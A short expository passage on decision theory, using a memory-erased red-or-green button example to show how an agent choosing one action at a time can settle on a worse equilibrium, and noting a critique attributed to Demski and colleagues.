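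If the agent instead chooses one action at a time, it has to trust its other choices, and it may keep choosing the worse option. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does better by choosing red, as in the worse equilibrium of the earlier coordination game. The first theorem for this kind of agent excludes such cases by assumption. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and try to replace it with conditions under which the agent has to reason about its own decisions.
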